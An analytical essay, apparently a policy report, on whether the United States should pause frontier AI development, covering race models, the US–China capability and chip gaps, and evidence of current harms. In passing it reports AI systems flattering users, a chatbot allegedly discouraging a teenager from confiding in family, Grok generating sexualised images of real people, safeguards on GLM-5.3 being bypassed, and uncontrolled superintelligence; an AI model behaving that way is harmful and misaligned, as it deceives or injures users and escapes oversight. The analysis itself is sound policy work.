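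Pausing is much harder to justify when the rival keeps racing. The state's chance of a safe win falls from 42.5% to 18.2%, while the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival will probably win and bring its own risk. Giving up 24.3 percentage points in the chance of a safe win to cut the chance of catastrophe by 2.7 points makes sense only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

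The same formulas give the thresholds for other cases:

| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level race | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Level race, σ raised to 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Level race, W lowered to 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Leader, with a gap of 0.2 | any cost | 1.35 |
| Follower, with a gap of 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides race or both pause. If the leader pauses while the follower races, its chance of winning drops to 62%, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to 5.7%. The leader should therefore pause alone if it considers a catastrophe more than 1.35 times as bad as winning is good. The follower has a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but 38% if it races against a pausing leader. It keeps racing unless it considers a catastrophe more than 3.56 times as bad as winning is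 good.

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds" that these thresholds create. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both would pause if each could rely on the other, so this is the assurance game. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

A level race is in Preemption when C is below 1.59, in Trust from 1.59 to 8.86, and in Safe Harmony above that. With a gap of 0.2, the race is in Preemption below 1.35, in Subversion from 1.35 to 3.56, and in Safe Harmony above that. There is no Trust world because a leader that will pause anyway doesn't need reassurance. In this model, then, a unilateral pause can be stable, and the leader is the country best placed to make one.

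That runs against the usual American argument that being ahead is a reason to hurry, but it depends on what Roussel and colleagues mean by a pause. In their model, a paused state can still win the race, so it must still be developing superintelligence, but with maximum care. If the leader actually stopped training, its chance of winning would shrink every month the follower kept working. The gap in the model is also measured in abstract units, and nobody has established how many months a gap of 0.2 represents.

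Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would push the world towards a stable pause. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. The trend is therefore less clear among American leaders than among researchers. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The algebra is correct regardless, but the affiliation is a reason for some extra caution about the claimed trend.

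### What people do in a race

The models assume that states calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by pairing participants in a simple race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

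The researchers predicted that players facing a 90% risk would behave more safely than players facing a 60% risk, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

A rival's behaviour mattered more. After an opponent chose unsafe development, the odds that a player would do so in the next round were nearly twice as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the full analysis, the effect of race position was barely statistically significant, and only when the researchers controlled for each player's first move. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them.

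The setback in this game falls only on the player who took the risk, as in *To regulate or not*, a 2019 race model, so it resembles harm at home more than loss of control. If governments behaved like these players, a rise in h might change their conduct less than the payoff tables suggest, and visible restraint by a rival might change it more. However, the players were members of the public playing for small stakes, and none of them had to face voters who had suffered the setback, so their behavior is a poor guide to a cabinet's.

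### What the models leave out

Apart from the repeated games, these models treat the race as a single decision that nobody can revise. A real government can stop for three months, watch what its rival does and start again. If the rival keeps racing, the government loses up to three months of its lead, so a short unilateral pause is less risky than the zero in the payoff table implies, unless those months decide the race. But being able to restart easily also makes a pause less stable, because the rival has less reason to trust that it will last.

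The models also represent each country as one decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that a president who faces an election every four years may choose differently from a nation that cares about the long run. American companies race one another, so they could be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma while the two countries are in an assurance game.

The risk figures are assumptions too. Roussel and colleagues took their 15% from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. If the risk were 5%, the thresholds in a level race would change from 1.59 and 8.86 to 2.93 and 5.16. A mutual pause would be harder to sustain but a unilateral one easier, because the model assumes that taking less risk also yields less speed. Nobody knows whether this holds for real AI development.

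Governments' beliefs about the danger may matter more than the true figures. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the danger the same way. If Beijing feared loss of control and Washington did not, Washington would race, and Beijing might have to race too.

Nearly all the models in which a mutual pause is stable depend on a danger that crosses borders. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) stress that a superintelligence that escaped control might dominate everyone, including the country that won the race. Most existing harms, however, fall on the country that deploys the product, although companies also sell chatbots abroad and AI agents can attack computers anywhere.

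The payoff table above adds a domestic harm, h, to the model of Roussel and colleagues, which gives a rough estimate of how large h must be to favor a pause. In a level race where a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause becomes stable if h exceeds about 7% of the value of winning. If h exceeds about 22%, a country does better to pause even if its rival keeps racing. Those are enormous harms if winning means supremacy over every other state. But if a catastrophe is 1.5 times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable once h exceeds only about 1%.

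Existing harms could therefore be enough to make governments pause if they are already close to doing so for fear of catastrophe, but governments are unlikely to pause over those harms alone while they believe that winning the AI race would bring a decisive advantage.

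## How close the race is and what a pause would cost the leader

How much the United States would give up by pausing depends partly on how far ahead it is, and published estimates of its lead range from about two to ten months. Most of them compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

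### How many months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since, because nobody has released a better open-weight model. If Raschka had counted from October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi, the gap would have been 52 days. So the figure depends a good deal on the date of the last release. It also covers only publicly available models, and companies in both countries may have better ones they haven't released.

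The lead is longer in cybersecurity than in general ability. In October, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). For general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months.

Britain's AI Security Institute found something similar with an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

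The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models towards public tests, deliberately or not, which makes followers look closer to the leader than they are.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead at 2.7%, but a percentage gap in test scores doesn't convert into months, and its size depends on the scale. On Raschka's index, the best American model scores 368 and Kimi 337, a gap of about 8%. On a different index in October, the leader scored 58 and Kimi 55, a gap of about 5% (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

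A fair estimate of the lead is three months in general ability and seven months in harder or more dangerous skills. Amodei's estimate of up to 6 to 12 months is higher than most of these measurements, though he can see unreleased models.

### The much wider gap in chips

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

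Chip production shows a similar gap between the two countries, which a comparison of two buildings could not establish on its own. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip is also about one-seventh as powerful as Nvidia's, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

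China has much less trouble with buildings and electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, so the American lead is only about two to one.

Chinese companies take months to match the leader's models, but they would take years if computing power were all that mattered. If better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level by two-thirds every year, a company with one-fourteenth of the leader's computing power would need about 2.4 years to match a model the leader trained today.

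One reason is that Chinese companies don't rely on Chinese chips, because they have smuggled in Nvidia's and rented many more abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year. That is about 12 times the capacity of the Inner Mongolia site. Another reason is that training one model takes only part of a country's chips. American companies also use theirs to serve customers and run experiments, and several of them duplicate one another's work.

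The last big reason is distillation. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for training their own.

A test score measures how good one copy of a model is, but a country that can run 25 times as many copies of an equally good model could get far more research, software or military planning out of it.

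### What Washington can restrict

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Those controls widened the gap in computing power, while smuggling and foreign data centres narrowed it again. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control office, BIS (2026), issued a rule against remote access to these chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one.

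Losing access to overseas computing could hurt Moonshot badly. According to Parekh, the company got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips helped to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely.

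American AI companies have made distillation harder. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. This affects the gap in models but not the gap in chips. In October, DeepSeek researchers put the American lead at three to six months and estimated that it could grow to nine months if distillation stopped working altogether. Parekh takes this from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

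In the longer run, the controls may help Huawei, which they were supposed to hold back. Each Chinese laboratory that loses access to Nvidia's chips becomes a likely customer for Huawei, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who say the restrictions give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips faster. But Huawei cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and Somala and Bye doubt that China will make its own before 2030. The controls should therefore have their greatest effect in the next few years, which is also when an American pause would be most likely.

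### Six months off

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and pauses for T months. If the follower keeps a share f of its usual speed when it has no leader to copy, it makes up f × T months of ground, and the remaining lead is:

L − f × T

For a six-month pause, like the one proposed in 2023, this gives:

| Lead before the pause | Follower keeps its full speed (f = 1) | Follower slows to half speed (f = 0.5) |
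|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | China 3 months ahead | Level |
| **7 months** | US 1 month ahead | US 4 months ahead |

The longest pause that doesn't let China overtake is the lead, L, divided by f. With a three-month lead, that is three months if f is 1 and six months if f is 0.5. With a seven-month lead, it is seven and 14 months respectively.

The formula probably overstates the lead that would remain after a pause. Under a training pause, existing American models stay on sale, so Chinese companies could keep copying them until they drew level and would slow down only after that. If so, a seven-month lead shrinks to one month during a six-month pause, even if f is 0.5. A three-month lead disappears after three months, and China finishes the pause 1.5 months ahead instead of level. The leader would lose less to a follower that could only copy, because that follower would stop advancing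 once it drew level.

America would also keep its chips during a training pause. If the pause ended with China three months ahead, American companies could restart with far more computing power than their Chinese rivals and could study any models those rivals had published. Congress would risk more by stopping the construction of data centres, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose, because that would reduce America's lead in computing power, the advantage China finds hardest to copy.

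A deployment halt affects the leader differently. If the government took a harmful chatbot off the market while its maker continued to train new models, T would be zero, and the chatbot would be harder to distil. But the company would lose revenue and user feedback, which help to pay for and improve the next model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could gain an advantage by training directly on user feedback, and treats the long-run contest between open and closed models as mainly economic. A long halt on all chatbots could therefore slow the frontier considerably, while a halt on one company's chatbot for children would hardly affect it.

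When a single company pauses, L is the country's lead, not the company's. Anthropic's six-week delay shortens America's lead by at most six weeks, and by less if OpenAI or Google releases a better model in the meantime.

### How much of China's speed comes from copying

Nobody has measured f. The best-known evidence comes from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods largely secret, yet DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later (130 days by Raschka's count).

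This shows that a strong follower can catch up quickly once it knows that something works, but not how long DeepSeek would have needed without o1. DeepSeek published a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, only ten weeks after o1 appeared, so it may well have been working on the idea already. If it was, f is higher than the episode suggests.

The estimate from DeepSeek's researchers gives a rough range for f. If the gap took a year to widen from between three and six months to nine months, China would have lost three to six months in 12, which puts f between 0.5 and 0.75. If it took two years, f would be between 0.75 and about 0.88. Moonshot's forecast implies an f of 0.5 or less, assuming each release is an equal step forward, but it concerns the loss of computing power, not the loss of a leader to copy.

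Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence for a higher figure. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot had earlier attributed Kimi K3's leap in performance mainly to its own new architecture rather than distillation. On Raschka's measure, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro. But the defences had been in force for less than two months, and Moonshot could have collected its training data before they took effect.

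Chinese companies can also lead when there is nobody to copy. Everlyn and colleagues call ByteDance's Seedance the state of the art in video generation. So f is certainly above zero in at least some fields.

A better test is now under way. If the new defences and chip rules hold, the lag of each Chinese release over the next year should show how much they matter. A gap that grew from four months to seven in a year would imply an f of 0.75, and one that grew to ten months would imply 0.5. The effects of the two restrictions will be hard to separate because they began so close together, but a government considering a pause could leave both in place, so it mainly needs to know their combined effect. The test would overstate f somewhat, because American companies will keep showing their rivals what is possible, which they would stop doing in a real pause.

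The more Chinese progress depends on copying American models, the less ground the United States would lose by pausing, because China would have fewer new models to copy. American officials who complain about distillation have not reckoned with this. People who believe China steals most of its progress should be less afraid of a pause than people who credit that progress to Chinese engineers.

### A race without a finish line

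Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that there is no race to win. They say the space race ended when somebody reached the moon, but military AI has no such endpoint. In their view, the only lasting victory would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. They think politicians who want that should say so instead of talking about winning a race.

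Arbel and Tokson also argue that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it too, because AI knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its smaller models on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly assembled teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. Spies can also steal work that companies don't publish.

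Arbel and Tokson discuss two technologies, stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines, whose leaders kept their advantage for decades because it depended on factories, enormous investment and practical skills that are hard to write down. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, online services and researchers who change jobs.

That is true of AI methods but much less true of the chips AI runs on. Chinese chips are years behind largely because China cannot get the lithography machines that Arbel and Tokson cite as their exception. A supporter of racing can therefore answer that America's lead rests on technology that spreads slowly. This is the best reply to Arbel and Tokson, but it supports export controls more than it supports racing. If the durable advantage is in chips, America would keep most of it through six months without training new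 models.

Brose thinks recursive self-improvement could make a lead permanent. This is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson, who argue that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will eventually limit progress. A follower would then catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves.

They wrote this in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to that summer, so an early slowdown looks less likely now than it did then. The limits they list also partly favour America, which has far more of the hardware. If a leader could do something irreversible during a temporary lead, it might not need a permanent one.

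Arbel and Tokson reply that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might be unable to disable them. A temporary lead in AI would be decisive only if it could overcome nuclear deterrence, and nobody has shown that it could. They concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", but think it would be reckless to build it before anyone knows how to control it.

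Even so, they do not recommend a pause. They think an American lead is worth having, as it is in other industries, and that governments should weigh it against safety in the ordinary way. They favour a measured pace and cooperation on standards.

### Is China trying to win the same thing?

The Chinese government talks mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products and public services, with a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that April that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. China also has an advantage in using AI in factories. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

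Beijing has also accepted delays that a government racing to superintelligence would try to avoid. It blocked imports of Nvidia chips and pressed companies to buy Chinese ones, even though they are much weaker. This policy makes much more sense if Beijing expects a long industrial competition and wants to be self-sufficient than if it thinks the next two years will decide the outcome.

Some Chinese companies do state goals like those of their American rivals. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap to artificial superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI.

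Wu's roadmap shows that the idea is respectable in Chinese business, but it is weak evidence about the state. Alibaba sells computing power, so it profits when customers expect AI to need much more of it. The government's interest in applications, though, may partly reflect a shortage of chips. A government without enough chips to train the largest models has good reason to say that those models are not what matters, and it could change its mind if it got more chips or saw America close to a breakthrough.

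The evidence suggests that China is competing hard for economic and industrial strength, and that some of its companies are pursuing superintelligence but its government has not committed to doing so. An American pause on training would set the United States back little in the industrial competition, because American firms could keep installing existing models. A broad halt to deployment would set it back much more. In a race to superintelligence, the training pause would be the larger setback.

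### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses, people could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." His language is dramatic, but it reflects a serious worry about what the Chinese state already does with technology. Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that police in Xinjiang used a data system that flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Better AI would make such surveillance cheaper and more thorough, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out the people who run it. A Chinese military advantage would also put Taiwan in more danger.

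Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their main point is hard to dispute, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If the world's best model came from a company that released its weights as Zhipu does, defenders would lose the months in which only they have access to its abilities.

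The other answer is that who leads matters less than what they lead in and by how much. If researchers cannot control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country built it. The Chinese Communist Party has a strong interest in preventing threats to its power, so it might be quicker than the US government to shut down a system that misbehaved. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American government or company could also abuse a decisive advantage. Chinese companies currently give their best models away, which spreads the danger but also makes it harder for the Chinese government to keep the benefits to itself.

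A six-month pause with today's gaps would not lead directly to permanent domination by an authoritarian state, though the first answer is convincing that such domination would be terrible. In the worst result in the table, China is three months ahead in models and years behind in chips. America now has a lead of roughly three months in general ability and has not been able to dominate anyone with it.

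Those three months could matter much more at the start of rapid self-improvement, when the leader's advantage might grow before the follower could respond. The leader therefore loses least by pausing well before that point. Since companies already use AI to speed up their research, a leader that waits for a larger lead before pausing could lose more.

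## Which harms have been shown, and how strong the evidence is

Good evidence that AI is hurting people has four parts: a record of the harm, a credible account of how an AI system caused it, an estimate of its size, and a comparison with what would have happened without AI. The comparison is the part most often missing. People lost jobs, copied homework and killed themselves long before ChatGPT, so a count of such events among AI users is weak evidence of harm without an estimate of how many would have happened anyway.

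The AI Incident Database, a public archive of mostly news reports, is useful for learning what can go wrong with AI, but not how often it does. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents from it in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Calculating a rate would require a count that captures a steady share of cases and the number of times people used AI, and the database has neither. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over about the same period, from 100 million to 300 million. If every incident had involved ChatGPT and journalists had reported the same share of incidents each year, incidents per user would have fallen by almost half (1.56 / 3 = 0.52). The entries also differ enormously in scale. A single incident can be one wrongful arrest or a welfare system that falsely accuses tens of thousands of people.

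The argument about a pause also depends on whether a harm comes from products already on sale or grows as frontier models improve, and on whether haste caused it. Haste is easiest to show when a company released a product without a safeguard, even though a working one was available.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are the easiest harm to prove because the harmful image is itself the evidence. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in real photographs, and Grok posted the edited images publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated for the New York Times that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, about 41% of the 4.4 million images it posted in that time. It had posted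 about 312,000 images of all kinds in the previous nine days.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, counting images of men and children as well as women. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, were sexualised. With a sample that large, chance could shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate of 23,000 images of children rests on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could shift it by a fifth.

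The centre's definition of a sexualized image is a bigger problem than its sampling. It counted people in swimwear and didn't examine the prompts, so its 3 million includes pictures of people who never existed. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rate as 190 images a minute. The detection company Copyleaks counted only nonconsensual images in the stream it was watching on December 31 and found about one a minute, which it called conservative (Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*). Nobody knows how many of the 3 million images show real people who had not agreed, but even 1% would be 30,000.

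Surveys can count victims instead of pictures. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) describes a study in 11 countries, carried out with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT. Scaling up from children's own reports, the study estimated that at least 1.2 million children had images of them turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries, that was one child in 25. The estimate leaves out children who didn't know this had happened to them, and the study doesn't show which tools the abusers used.

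People faked nude photographs before AI, but doing it convincingly took skill and time, and few bothered. X's users probably would not have made even a small fraction of these images by hand.

The harm from sexualized images comes from existing products and depends little on the most advanced models. Apps that make fake nudes from photographs have circulated since at least 2019, and free image models are good enough to do the same. Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X extends well beyond Grok. Slower releases by the leading laboratories would not have stopped people from making these images.

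The Grok episode was avoidable, since X could have restricted the feature before launch. It did so on January 14, about two weeks after the surge began, and the fix was only partial. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing people in images, and that 29% of the sampled images of children remained accessible on January 15. Fedorczyk (2026), in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, argues that companies must build in safeguards from the start rather than add them later. xAI may have been careless rather than hasty, since competition with China did not require it to offer this feature.

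### Chatbots, self-harm and delusions

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, both of which could be true even if the parents' allegations are too.

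Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions and breakdowns. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle claims from several families, including the family of Sewell Setzer, who died at 14. The settlements did not determine whether the chatbots caused the harm.

These cases are unusually well documented because the transcripts record every word the chatbot wrote. They meet the first part of the test and partly meet the second, but nobody can tell from a transcript whether the person would still have died without the chatbot.

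The most quoted number on this subject comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced changes made with more than 170 mental health experts. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people, and hundreds of thousands more showed signs of psychosis or mania (TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025)).

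That million is a count of people in distress who talk to ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused the distress. In US government surveys, about 1.4% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them stayed in that state for five and a half weeks, 0.15% of adults would be in it in any given week, which matches OpenAI's figure without any contribution from a chatbot. The five and a half weeks is a made-up number, and ChatGPT's users are not a sample of American adults, but the calculation shows that OpenAI's figure is equally compatible with ChatGPT causing no suicidal thoughts and with it causing many.

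A more useful figure is how often the chatbot responds badly to someone in danger. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable responses from 77% to 91% in tests about suicide, and from 27% to 92% in tests about psychosis. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* adds that independent clinicians reviewing difficult cases found 52% fewer problematic answers than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote the standard and chose the tests, which is a reason to be wary of the improvement. The low starting score is harder to dismiss, since by the company's own measure, the model it offered until then mishandled nearly three-quarters of the test conversations about psychosis.

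OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can break down in long conversations, and several of the people in the lawsuits had talked to it for hours at a time.

Experiments have not settled the question for ordinary users. In 2025 Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The experiment also lacked the most important comparison, a group that went without a chatbot. A randomised trial in 2025 found that Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression. Chatbots may therefore be preventing some deaths while contributing to others, and nobody has measured the net effect.

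The case for blaming haste is stronger for flattery than for any other harm from ordinary consumer chatbots. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later admitted that it had no specific test for flattery before release. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials liked it. A few more weeks of testing might well have caught the problem.

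It is unclear whether the danger grows as frontier models advance. A more capable model can be more persuasive and remember more about its user, but the October update shows that a newer model can also be safer.

### Jobs

Economists have far better data on jobs than anyone has on chatbots and self-harm, but they still disagree about what is causing the patterns in that data.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups now have 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89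 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists the worker. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners.

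The weak point is education. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for that, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 and is barely distinguishable from chance. They warn that theirs is not an estimate of what AI caused. (Allowing for education may also remove part of the real effect, if AI does its damage by replacing what graduates learned at college.)

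Rising interest rates, rather than AI, may explain the fall in advertisements for jobs exposed to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that these advertisements began to fall before ChatGPT's release, around the time the Federal Reserve started raising rates sharply. Advertisements for junior and senior posts then fell roughly in parallel, which doesn't fit well with the theory that AI replaces beginners first.

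Young workers in the industries now exposed to generative AI also fell behind before the technology existed. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) measures how much worse young workers did than older ones in these industries, relative to other industries. In logarithms, the figure was -0.168 around the 2001 recession, -0.193 around the 2008–2009 recession, and -0.178 recently. Older workers in exposed industries also lost ground in both earlier slumps but have not recently, which is some evidence that AI is the cause this time.

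*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) comes close to the ideal study, which would compare employers that adopted AI with employers that did not. It linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers, in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, to government records. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Across all workers who used chatbots, the study ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2%.

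That is the strongest evidence against blaming AI. Its main weakness is that the records stop in December 2024, before companies had agents that could finish a day's work alone. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would also miss any employer that stopped hiring juniors because it expected to need fewer of them, or because a rival with AI had taken its customers.

Other studies find no general effect. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes work by Yale's Budget Lab in which the shares of Americans in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady after ChatGPT's release. But this result does not rule out large job losses. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that workers report saving only 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours with generative AI. If employers turned every saved hour into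 a job cut, a country with about 160 million workers would lose 2 to 3.5 million jobs. When Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab comparison, they could not exclude even this extreme case, although the margin was narrow. On their scale, full conversion of saved time into lost employment would score 0.36, and the data ruled out only values above 0.39.

Layoff announcements are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has eliminated. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in an economy where employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. The count may be too high because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since automation sounds better to investors than falling sales. It may be too low because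 it leaves out jobs that companies never advertise, and reduced hiring is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the damage. Goldman's model of AI's net effect in the industries it touches put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June.

The number of job cuts attributed to AI also swings too much to reflect changes in the technology. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, about a thirtieth as many.

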